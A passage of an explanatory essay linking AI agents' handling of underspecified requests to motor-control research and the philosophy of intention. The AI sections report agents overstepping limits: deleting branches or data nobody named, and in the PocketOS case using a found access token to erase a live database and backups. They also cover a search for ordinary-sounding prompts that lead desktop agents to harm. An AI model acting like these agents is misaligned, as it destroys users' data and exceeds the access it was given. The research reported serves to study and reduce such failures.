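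Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has a specific question to ask. An agent that finds three branches can ask which one the user means. When a request is very vague, the agent has no particular missing detail to ask about. A dangerous request may already be complete, such as "Delete `login-v1` from the server everyone uses."

That explains why the agents didn't ask for clarification, but it doesn't make the behaviour reasonable. A careful colleague who received a complete but risky request might still say "that's the live server, are you sure?" No agent refused outright in more than 2.5% of its runs, so refusals didn't make up for the missing questions. The test of blast radius was weaker than the others, though, because it had only two levels, and only the wording indicated the danger. The files and services were the same in both.

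The harness also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run that changed nothing. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking the user an explicit option, like any other tool, but they did not test this separately. Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did, so the model matters too.

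Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped about equally often in both (32.6% and 32.2% of runs). Its rate of safe successes was lower in the Codex harness, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. Making it easy to ask may therefore lead an agent to ask in cases it would have handled safely, while it still makes many of the dangerous guesses.

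### How much the benchmark can show

Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be more careful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. That comparison covers other kinds of misbehaviour besides guessing at a vague target, so it doesn't show how common such guessing still is.

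Ji and colleagues also switched off the confirmation step that many users have. That step might have stopped some of the oversteps, but perhaps not many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's requests to run commands. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers might have paid more attention if they had been working on their own projects.

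Each task in UnderSpecBench has one intended action. This makes scoring repeatable, but the scoring program may occasionally mark a defensible alternative as an error. It also gives no credit for a good question, even when the wording is so vague that asking is the best response. This scoring rule partly explains a low rate of safe success at the vaguest level. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs at that level, which is a more informative result.

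Finally, nobody gave the same 2,208 prompts to engineers, so there is no human baseline for how often people would guess wrong. People do sometimes guess wrong, and they caused some of the accidents on which the tasks were based. These include the loss of a live database at the software company GitLab in 2017 and an engineer's deletion of the component that let traffic into a live system. But engineers can also draw on knowledge of their colleagues and systems that the containers did not provide.

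### Ordinary requests on a desktop

A computer-use agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can change almost anything its user can. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary requests that lead such agents to do harm. In one example, a user wanted a new account with limited rights. When the agent edited the remote login settings, it turned on password login for every account, not just the new one, which made the whole computer easier to break into.

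Jones and colleagues started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, and prepared 361 slightly altered requests, each paired with a harm that could plausibly follow. An automatic search then revised the wording up to ten times, and other models rejected versions that were unrealistic or asked for the harm. The researchers counted only harm that the agent took deliberate steps towards, so clicking "Delete" when aiming for "Save" did not count.

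The table shows the percentage of starting requests for which the search found a harmful run:

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 86.7 |

The search continued until it found a failure or ran out of attempts, so these figures don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording had led to no harm in five runs. That suggests the new wording caused the harm, although ten attempts also give more chances for an accident than five. Opus faced a smaller sample of requests than Haiku, so the figures don't show that it is more dangerous. About 15% of the starting requests led Opus to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical.

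People checked some of the judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 79.5% of the runs they examined that it had marked harmful, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high. They also agreed on 98% of a sample of 50 runs it had marked harmless.

A second experiment is more informative about agents in general because it involved no further search. Jones and colleagues took 117 requests that people had confirmed led to harm with Haiku or Opus, and gave them unchanged to seven other agents. Each agent tried each request three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests led to harm at least once.

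Many of the successful requests left a limit implicit. For example, a vague request to clean up led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably preserve data, keep changes local or limit their access to what the task needs when a request doesn't mention these basic precautions.

### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it had a problem with login credentials.

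The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It sent the command using an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume belonged to the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. Some rental businesses then had no records for customers who arrived to collect their cars.

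PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed the following Monday (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*).

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same delay.

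Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case where the user meant the agent to stay in the test environment but the instruction did not enforce this. A user who says "delete the old branch" wants a deletion and leaves the target open. The PocketOS user, by contrast, wanted some routine work done, and the agent chose deletion to get past an obstacle.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent also had a written rule not to run destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. Most people would still take the rule as a warning against anything equally destructive.

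When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Live Science points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that they can tell users what they want to hear. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. If the explanation is accurate, the agent made both errors that Anthropic distinguishes, because it was overeager in choosing to delete anything and honestly mistaken about what the volume contained.

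A similar accident happened three months later with a newer model. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Are users to blame for vague requests?

Many people first respond to these accidents by saying that the user should have been more careful. One reader commented under Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, "You are responsible for your system." The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to its live system. Companies sometimes do the same. According to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*, Amazon blamed human error for a 13-hour outage in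 which one of its AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment.

Naming the exact target takes only a few words, and in UnderSpecBench it went with a rise in safe success from 8.6% to 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted. Only the programmer knows that "old" means "finished", and if nothing in the project shows this, the agent cannot discover it there, however careful it is. Users also decide what an agent can access, though Crane says he created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete a volume.

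Even when the request named a unique target, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. A request that seems complete still relies on unstated limits. A user who writes "Delete the branch `login-v1` from my machine" doesn't tell the agent to leave the other branches alone, to stop if Git refuses, or to keep away from keys it finds in other files. Jones and colleagues argue that a user could never list every such constraint, and that having to try would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

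Users also can't be expected to foresee which limit will matter. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor lost a year of lecture notes as well. Few people who want pages renumbered would think to add an instruction not to delete the notes. PocketOS did have a rule against destructive commands, but its wording didn't quite cover what happened.

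Who should fill a gap in an instruction depends partly on who can do so most easily. When an instruction could refer to any of three branches, only the user knows which one is meant, but the agent may be the only one to notice the ambiguity, so it has good reason to ask. Nearly every user would want a limit such as "don't destroy data that nobody mentioned", so a developer can build it into the agent once instead of relying on millions of users to remember to type it.

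Such a default still leaves the agent to judge what the user has authorized, which is hard even for a model that does nothing else. Anthropic uses a separate model to check Claude Code's actions before they run, and it examined dangerous actions that this model had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project), and the model took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on the server.

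## How human movement keeps the goal and varies the means

When an instruction leaves something unspecified, an agent has to guess, and a wrong guess can cause an accident. The goal of a human movement leaves far more unspecified, yet people usually achieve it. Someone reaching for a cup knows where the hand should end up but doesn't choose the angle of the elbow on the way, and that angle differs from one reach to the next. Motor scientists have studied for about a century how people achieve their goals so reliably with such variable movements.

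### The blacksmith's hammer

An arm can turn at the shoulder, elbow and wrist in seven independent ways, called degrees of freedom, but three numbers are enough to specify a fingertip's position in space. The extra degrees of freedom let a person hold a fingertip against a table while swinging the elbow up and down. Motor scientists call this **redundancy**: many movements achieve the same task equally well. Yet *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, points out that movements look remarkably alike from one attempt to the next and from one person to another. The question of how the nervous system manages so many degrees of freedom is known as Bernstein's problem, after the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein.

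Bernstein photographed people at equal intervals as they worked and calculated the speed and turning force at each joint, which could take months. *Forward to Bernstein* (Biryukova and Sirotkina, 2020) describes his 1923 study of hammer strokes, which compared two ways of swinging. The hammer moved faster when the upper arm swung out to the side than when the whole arm stayed in a vertical plane.

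Bernstein observed that a skilled blacksmith's hammer follows a more repeatable path than the joints of the arm that swings it. If the joints varied independently, their errors would add up at the hammer, so the joints must partly compensate for one another.

According to *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* (Martin, Reimann and Schöner, 2019), Bernstein's original evidence had two flaws. He lined up the repetitions by their final posture instead of their starting posture, which could make the ends look more alike than they were. He also compared variation in the hammer's position, measured in centimetres, with variation in the body's posture, measured in degrees, although the two units have no common scale. A later method solved the second problem by measuring both kinds of variation in the same units.

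### Two fingers and ten newtons

Suppose someone has to press with two fingers so that the total force is 10 newtons, and makes four attempts:

| Attempt | First finger | Second finger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

The average is 5 newtons for each finger. On a graph with one finger's force on each axis, all the pairs that add up to 10 lie on a straight line. This line is the **uncontrolled manifold**, the set of combinations that leave the result of the task unchanged. (A manifold can be a line, a surface or a counterpart in more dimensions.)

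Each attempt's deviation from the average has a part along this line and a part across it. The first attempt deviates by (1, −1), which is entirely along the line and has a squared length of 2. The third deviates by (0.1, 0.1), which is entirely across it and has a squared length of 0.02. The variance in each direction is the average over the four attempts:

along the line: (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.0

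across the line: (0 + 0 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.01

The forces therefore have 100 times as much variance in the direction that doesn't affect the total as in the direction that does. Each finger's force has a variance of 0.505. If the two forces varied independently, their total would have a variance of 1.01, but it has a variance of 0.02 because when one finger presses harder, the other usually presses less.

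For an arm, researchers do the same calculation with joint angles, and the manifold is the set of all postures that keep the hand in one place. Martin and colleagues report that studies have found the same pattern in many kinds of movement and at different ages, and often in patients with movement disorders.

### Correcting only what matters

Skilled movements vary more in ways that don't affect the goal than in ways that do. In an older explanation of skilled movement, the nervous system picks one detailed trajectory out of the many possible ones, then corrects any departure from it. If people worked this way, they would correct harmless departures as readily as harmful ones, and the variation wouldn't be so uneven.

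In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), Todorov and Jordan proposed that the nervous system approximates **optimal feedback control**. In this theory, a control law continually turns the latest estimate of the body's state into muscle commands, without a planned trajectory. A control law is a policy in the sense used here, but it minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. The cost typically combines task errors with effort.

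The central quantity is the optimal cost-to-go, v\*(x, t). This is the cost that a person in state x at time t can expect from then until the end of the movement, if the control law is the best possible. It is the counterpart of the value V⋆ in reinforcement learning. If x̄ is the average state at that time and Δx is a deviation from it, the deviation is redundant when

v\*(x̄ + Δx, t) − v\*(x̄, t) = 0

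At the moment when a fingertip has to touch its target, geometry alone determines which postures are redundant, because any posture that puts the fingertip there will do. Halfway through the reach, effort and accuracy matter too. If the elbow is too high, the finger may still be able to reach the target, but only with more effort or less accuracy. The cost-to-go includes that added effort and lost accuracy.

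Under the **minimal intervention principle**, an optimal controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Correcting any other deviation gains nothing and can do harm. Every correction takes effort, and it also adds some error because noise in the muscles grows with the size of the command.

To see the effect of noise, suppose each finger's correction has a random error with a standard deviation of 20% of the correction's size. One rule restores the total force to 10 newtons, and the other restores each finger's force to 5 newtons.

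| Current forces | Rule | Corrections | Random error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | Restore the total | none | 0 |
| (6, 4) | Restore each finger | −1 and +1 | 0.28 |
| (6, 5) | Restore the total | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.14 |
| (6, 5) | Restore each finger | −1 and 0 | 0.20 |

With forces of 6 and 4, the total is right, and correcting each finger's force only disturbs that total. With forces of 6 and 5, both rules move the total toward its target, but sharing the correction between the fingers adds less noise than making it with one finger. Motor scientists call this kind of coupling, in which several muscles or joints act as a unit, a synergy. Todorov and Jordan argue that synergies result from optimal control and need no separate mechanism.

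They proved for a broad class of systems that, when deviations are small, the strength of a correction depends on how the cost-to-go changes in the direction of the deviation. If it doesn't change, the controller doesn't correct the deviation. If a random push brings the arm into a state with a lower cost-to-go, the controller moves the arm further in the same direction.

In the garden with two equally long routes to the gate, the means were open because several policies were equally good. Here, a single best policy can produce a different movement every time, because it responds to noise as it arises. A reward or cost function can therefore determine the policy completely even though the movements vary.

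### From simulated points to real arms

Todorov and Jordan simulated two points moving along a line. Each point had its own noisy motor, and the controller received their positions, speeds and forces 50 milliseconds late. In the "Difference" task, the points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, wherever that was. They always stopped close together, but the place varied substantially. In the "Sum" task, they started together and had to stop with their midpoint at zero. The midpoint varied little, while the distance between the points varied more. Both tasks used the same kind of motor, so the different pattern came from the change of goal.

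In a third task, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets, or via points, and stop at a final one, which gave an S-shaped path. The paths varied least at the via points. When the researchers increased the penalty for missing one of them, the paths varied even less there.

In *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control* (2007), Liu and Todorov found that when people reached for an elongated target, their landing points spread out along its length, and they made weaker corrections in that direction.

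A stranger finding is also good evidence for the theory. Seven people moved a pointer 30 centimetres to a target that sometimes jumped 5 centimetres to one side on the way. If it jumped late, they stopped short of its new position even though they had enough time to reach it, since an accurate 5-centimetre movement takes a little under 300 milliseconds. The optimal controller also stopped short, because it has to bring the hand to rest at the end of a movement, and strong corrections of position near the end make that harder.

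This explanation implies that people should correct more fully if they don't have to stop. Liu and Todorov tested this with eight people who reached around an obstacle to a board held by a robot. They had to touch the board gently in one condition and could hit it hard in the other. They corrected for more of a late target jump when they could hit the board, as the model had predicted, and ten people in a further experiment did the same.

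The obstacle experiment also tested whether people steer around an obstacle by aiming for an imaginary point beside it. If they did, their movements should have varied less near that point, as they do near real via points, but no such drop in variability appeared. People also began to correct for a jump before their hands had cleared the obstacle, which they had no reason to do if they were still aiming for an intermediate point.

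### What a fixed trajectory costs

A designer could still make a controller follow a fixed trajectory by penalizing every departure from it. Todorov and Jordan proved that this generally worsens performance on the original task. Their geometric proof covers any number of added penalties, but a few lines of algebra are enough for one.

Let J be the expected cost of the task, K the expected cost of departing from the trajectory, and λ the weight on K. Suppose control law A is the best for a small weight λ₁, and B is the best for a larger weight λ₂. Then

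J_A + λ₁K_A ≤ J_B + λ₁K_B

J_B + λ₂K_B ≤ J_A + λ₂K_A

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives K_B ≤ K_A, so B follows the trajectory at least as closely as A. Substituting this into the first inequality gives J_A ≤ J_B, so B does no better than A at the task. If each weight has only one best control law and the two laws differ, B does strictly worse than A at the task.

The result holds however well the designer chooses the trajectory. In the finger example, each finger's average over the four attempts is exactly 5 newtons, yet a rule that returns each finger to 5 newtons still adds error to the total. However, the proof covers only the costs in J. If J leaves out something that matters, a fixed trajectory may protect it.

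### Do people leave harmless variation alone?

The variance along the uncontrolled manifold shows how far people stray, but not whether they eventually come back. To find out, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas asked 12 people to hold a small object still for 68 seconds at a time with the thumb, index finger and middle finger (*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, 2013). The forces could vary in three ways. All three digits could squeeze harder together, or one finger could press harder while the other eased off, and neither would move the object. But if the thumb pressed harder while the fingers eased off, the object would move. More than 98% of the variation was of the two kinds that wouldn't move the object.

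They then measured how quickly the forces wandered over different lengths of time. An exponent of 0.5 means a random walk with no correction. A lower number means that a rise tends to be followed by a fall, which suggests correction, and a higher number means that changes tend to continue. The approximate averages were:

| Type of variation | 1–50 milliseconds | About 250–500 milliseconds | 3.5–7 seconds |
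|---|---|---|---|
| All digits squeeze together (harmless) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Index and middle finger trade force (harmless) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Thumb against both fingers (moves the object) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

People apparently corrected the harmless variation too, though more weakly or more slowly. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas regard this as a counterexample to the minimal intervention principle and propose a continuum from weaker to stronger control. More recently, De and Latash (*Stability of movement by a multi-element system*, 2026) had people hold a total force with two fingers of each hand. The forces wandered and drifted both along and across the uncontrolled manifold, and the wandering tended to reverse after about half a second.

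The grasping result is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. In half the trials, a screen showed people their total squeeze and they had to keep it on a target line, so controlling it was part of the task. The way people traded force between their fingers is better evidence, because nobody asked them to control that. The lack of correction within 50 milliseconds, even for variation that moves the object, is expected under the theory because its own simulations delay feedback by that long.

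A more general reply is that "harmless" here means only that the object stays still. The object can still fall if the squeeze drifts too low, the hand can tire if it drifts too high, and a finger can slip if it presses at too sharp an angle. Such deviations raise the cost-to-go, so by Todorov and Jordan's definition they are not redundant, and an optimal controller would correct them gently. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle harder to test, because whenever people correct a deviation that seems irrelevant, a defender can say that it must have mattered.

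Mistry, Theodorou and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints*, report a further difficulty for the theory. Sixteen people held the handle of a robot and reached 25 centimetres to a target, without seeing their hand on the way. The robot pushed the hand to the right as it sped up and back towards the target as it slowed down. With practice, people resisted the push and brought their paths back towards the straight line they had followed before. Nobody had told them which path to take, and they could have reached the target with little extra effort by letting the robot push their hand off that line.

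Mistry and colleagues kept optimal control but added a penalty for moving sideways to the cost function. The penalty fades during the reach, and with it the model produced nearly straight paths. They argue that this makes movement more robust, because someone who misjudges the forces on the arm is safer on a familiar path than on one that saves effort only if the judgement is right. In contrast, Izawa and colleagues, whose work they discuss, concluded in 2008 that people who adapt to a new force aim only for accuracy and low effort. They based this on the finding that people can end up with a path quite different from their original one.

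*Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control* (2025) found that when a target changed shape during a reach, people made less use of the change if they were also exposed to an unfamiliar force. This result also fits the idea that people rely less on harmless variation while they are unsure of the forces.

Habit may also determine details that the task leaves open. In *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick* (2024), people moved the tip of a stick with both hands, and only the direction of the tip mattered. When the researchers secretly rotated the direction shown on the screen, people corrected the tip's direction without realizing it. They also changed the tilt of the stick, just as they did when they deliberately aimed in that direction. A controller that ignored tilt would not need to keep it linked to the tip's direction.

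People don't always move variation to where it is harmless. *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* (2012) used a task in which horizontal errors mattered more than vertical ones, and found no evidence that people traded one for the other in response to rewards or costs. Because they couldn't see the obstacles, they may not have known the costs well enough, but the theory assumes that the controller knows them.

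### Is optimal feedback control the right default?

Even if people do leave harmless variation alone, they may not do it by optimal feedback control. *Optimality, stochasticity, and variability in motor behavior* (2008) argues that the theory is too complex to accept as a default hypothesis. Its main objection is that a modeller has to choose the weights in the cost function, which set how much a centimetre of error counts against a unit of effort, and different weights give different patterns of speed during the same reach. The theory doesn't determine which weights are right, so it doesn't fully explain why people settle on one movement.

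The paper's alternative controller requires the movement to reach the target and minimizes only effort. At each moment, it computes the least effortful way to the target from its current estimate of the body's state, ignoring how noise will affect the rest of the movement. This simpler controller's movements also varied mostly in harmless directions, so the minimal intervention principle, which the paper keeps as a central concept, doesn't depend on the full theory.

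Other models produce the same lopsided variation by quite different means, so it is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Martin and colleagues simulated an arm that follows a planned path for the hand but not for each joint. If something pushes the elbow aside without moving the hand, the arm keeps the new posture instead of returning to the old one. The model in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (2020) needs no sensory feedback. It stiffens the arm by tensing opposing muscles together, and the hand still varies most in the direction that doesn't matter to the task.

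We can learn more from experiments that disturb a movement, because they show what people correct and when. Liu and Todorov's results also partly answer the complaint about weights. They asked people to treat the time limit as strict, but when the target jumped late, people often ran over time to get closer to the target. That looks more like weighing one cost against another than meeting a fixed requirement. When the experimenters made a gentle stop less important, people changed their movements as the model predicted. This supports the idea of a mixed cost, although the modeller still has to estimate the weights from behaviour.

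### When open means are a strength

The case that skilled people exploit redundancy is stronger than the case for any particular account of how they do it. They keep the result steady partly by letting other parts of the movement vary. A controller that had to repeat one exact movement would be less accurate and use more effort. Todorov and Jordan's argument about fixed trajectories is mathematical, so it also applies to a machine with noisy motors.

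The benefit of letting the movement vary depends on what the cost function includes. Suppose a cup stands behind a lit candle, and a robot's cost function leaves out the flame. The best control law takes the hand through the flame if that path is slightly shorter. A fixed path around the candle would prevent this, at some loss of accuracy. Adding the flame to the cost function would also protect the hand, and leave the controller free to vary the rest of the movement.

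People seldom need to be told about the candle. They already care about pain, fatigue and dropped objects, which may be why people in the grasping experiment controlled forces that the instructions didn't mention. A robot's cost function includes such things only if its designer wrote them in or the robot learned them.

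## Intention and automatic control in human skill

In the experiments on reaching and gripping, researchers told people what to achieve. Outside the laboratory, people set their own goals, and philosophers of action ask how much of their own behavior people intend. Someone who picks up a cup plainly intends to pick it up, but it is less clear whether that person also intends the grip and, if not, what connects the intention to the muscles.

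### One act, many descriptions

Suppose a programmer types `git clean -fdx` in the project folder described at the start. The programmer moves a few fingers, runs a command, clears the build files and deletes a settings file with a password in it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that all of these can describe a single act, which is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The programmer intends to clear the build files but doesn't intend to delete the password, having forgotten about it.

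Descriptions of an act also differ in how much detail they give. Brozzo (2017), in *Motor Intentions*, gives the example of a pianist who is at once playing the piano, playing a trill, and alternating two keys with thumb and middle finger. The pianist surely intends the first and probably the second. Brozzo asks how far down this list intention extends.

People's intentions usually contain little detail at first. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that plans are partial, and that people fill them in later. Someone who intends to go to a concert next week has settled that they will go, but may still have to work out how to get there. The plan also has to fit their other plans and beliefs, so someone who thinks the journey takes half an hour can't rationally plan to do it in 15 minutes.

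People can also decide the details of a plan in advance, with a rule such as "when I get home, I'll put on my running shoes". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls these rules implementation intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, report ample evidence that they make people more likely to reach their goals. In Gollwitzer's explanation, the cue (here, getting home) starts the action automatically. But the cue can also start the action when something unforeseen has made it a bad idea. People can avoid this by leaving the details until later, but they then risk being unprepared.

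### Three levels of intention

Many philosophers distinguish an intention for the future from an intention to act now. Elisabeth Pacherie added a third level, which covers the movement itself. Here is how the three levels might divide the work when someone brings a partner a cup of tea:

| Level | Example | What it adds | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Bring my partner tea at eight | A goal and a plan that fits other plans and beliefs | Whether carrying on still makes sense |
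| Proximal | Pick up this cup now | A link to the objects and the moment | Whether the action is working in the situation the person perceives |
| Motor | Open the fingers this far, at this angle | The details of the movement | Whether the movement is precise and smooth |

On Bratman's account, the present intention replaces the intention for the future when the time comes to act. In Pacherie's model, all three levels stay active, and only the distal level can check that side effects and changes of plan don't defeat the reasons for acting.

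Suppose someone is making tea as a kindness to a partner who has slept badly, and the kettle starts to whistle. There is no error at the motor level, because the hand closes on the right cup and spills nothing. There is little to correct at the proximal level either, because the person is making tea as planned. Only someone who remembers why they are making the tea has a reason to take the kettle off the heat to spare the partner the noise.

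Pacherie introduced the motor level partly to solve an old puzzle about how an intention can cause the intended movement without the person making it on purpose. In an example that Mylopoulos and Pacherie borrow, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but emotion makes him weak and he sinks to his knees. Pacherie argues that his intention caused the movement through his emotions, bypassing the motor level.

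That level uses **motor representations**, states of the motor system that specify the details of a movement and guide it. People also form motor representations when they imagine an action or watch someone else perform it, so Pacherie uses "motor intention" only for those that produce an action. These states also reflect what the person is about to do next. For example, people grasp a cup differently if they are about to turn it upside down than if they are about to drink from it.

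### Does an intention determine the movement?

An intention to pick up a cup leaves open the type of grip, the force, and the direction and angle of the reach. On the **determination** view, the intention and some background conditions together fix these details. On the **biasing** view, the intention makes a range of movements more likely, and perception and context settle which one occurs.

Daniel Burnston's argument for biasing starts from the fact that many grips suit the same intention. Cups differ in size, shape, position and material, and even a single cup allows several grips. Yet each time someone picks up a cup, the hand moves in one particular way. The intention is the same each time, so it cannot explain why the movements differ.

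Making the intention more specific does little to determine the movement. Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, points out that an intention to grasp the ice cream cone, rather than just the ice cream, still fits many different grasps. This is the arm's redundancy again, described in terms of intention.

Someone who thinks the intention determines the grip could count the cup's shape and position as background conditions. The intention would then be only one of several things that determine the grip, which is most of what the biasing view claims.

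Some experiments show that factors other than intention also affect how people grasp objects. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe one by McIntosh and Lashley, who used two well-known British brands of matchbox, one 25% larger than the other, and made a copy of the larger brand's box in the smaller size. People opened their hands wider for this copy than for a real box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size. In both cases they intended to pick up a matchbox, so the difference came from what they had learned about the brands. In another study, people were slower to grip a hammer in an unusual way, apparently because seeing a hammer activates the usual grip.

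The philosopher Wayne Wu proposes that intention influences action through attention. Someone who intends to take the milk out of the fridge attends to the carton, and its position and shape then determine the direction of the reach and how the hand opens. Burnston goes further, proposing that objects activate the actions they make possible, and that these actions compete. A person's needs and plans favor some over others, as when thirst makes a water jug stand out.

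Ellen Fridland, a philosopher who studies skill, holds that some intentions do determine the means. Fridland distinguishes a general intention, which specifies an end, from a **practical intention**, which specifies how to reach it. A novice and an expert on a ski lift may share the general intention of skiing down the slope, but the expert has a better practical intention because it specifies more exactly how to do it. The distinction is relative to the person's plan. Chopping tomatoes is a means of making a sauce, but it becomes the end when the cook considers which knife and cut to use.

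The two views conflict less than they seem to. Fridland accepts that intentions don't specify the fine details of a movement, because the motor system adjusts these too quickly. A gymnast can intend to do a slow cartwheel with a pause at the top, which settles the technique but not the angle of each wrist. Burnston's argument holds for these fine details, while Fridland is right that intentions can specify much more than the outcome, and more in some people than in others. It is hard to find anyone who claims that intentions determine every detail of a movement. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that Burnston classes their theory as a determination view, although it leaves many details to attention and context.

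### How an intention connects with the motor system

People may know little about the means they use, even when they are skilled. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) describes a study by Logan and Crump of typists who averaged 68 words a minute. When they had to type only the letters in a word that one hand normally types, they became much slower and less accurate. They could type the whole word easily but did not know which hand typed which letters.

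Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, use the term **interface problem** for the question of how an intention, such as to type a word, leads to the right movements. They argue that motor representations, like intentions, can represent outcomes. For example, a person grasps something with ordinary pliers by closing the hand and with reverse pliers by opening it, yet some activity in the motor system corresponds to grasping in both cases. So when a person decides to pull a lever, both the intention and the motor representation specify that outcome, and something must explain why they match.

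Intentions and motor representations are hard to relate because they seem to have different formats. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that intentions resemble sentences, since they can take part in reasoning, while motor representations have their own format, which reflects what the body can do. Similarly, a line on a map and a set of written directions can describe the same route, but nobody can compare them without translating.

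Part of their evidence comes from a task in which people judged whether a rotated picture showed a left or right hand. Participants did worse when the hand was in a position that would be awkward for a real hand, and no such effect appeared with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, did not show this difference between hands and letters.

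Butterfill and Sinigaglia reject the idea that the brain translates intentions into the format of motor representations, because nobody knows how it would do so. They suggest that an intention can instead **defer** to a motor representation. "Follow this route!" can refer to a line on a map without describing it. Similarly, someone who has imagined several ways of making a move can settle on one and think "Do that!", where "that" picks out the action through its motor representation. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the person must still pick out the right motor representation, which seems to require the translation that deferral was supposed to avoid.

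Their own answer relies on **motor schemas**, which are stored outlines of types of action. A schema for reaching contains what all reaches have in common and leaves open values such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow. Perception and attention help fill these in. A person who learns to do something also acquires an executable concept of it, which connects to the schema. A figure-skating fan may recognize a triple salchow and think about it, but only someone who can do the jump has the executable concept. An intention that contains this concept activates the schema.

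Shepherd replies that this leaves the connection unexplained, since the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema to the motor system. Shepherd thinks some intentions have **dual content**, meaning that they specify the same outcome in both a conceptual and a motor format. A former basketball player who plans a shot can reason about it and also specify it in motor terms. Mylopoulos and Pacherie doubt that the evidence requires dual content, since two separate but closely coordinated states could produce the same behaviour. One could also ask how the two formats interact within a single intention. Shepherd answers that people combine information in different formats all the time, so explaining how they do it is a general problem for cognitive science, not one specific to action.

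None of the three answers describes the mechanism in much detail, but in all three, practice or experience helps make the connection. Shepherd accepts that after enough repetition, a thought such as "grasp my mug" may call up the right schema on its own. Burnston thinks the problem arises only if we assume that an intention must produce one specific movement. If it only biases a competition, there is no exact match to explain. That removes much of the puzzle, although an intention to pull the lever must still favour pulling over pushing.

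### Are motor intentions really intentions?

Brozzo objects to calling every motor representation that guides an action an intention. In Brozzo's view, people should be able to become aware of their intentions and integrate them with their other attitudes, and should count as irrational if their intentions conflict with their beliefs.

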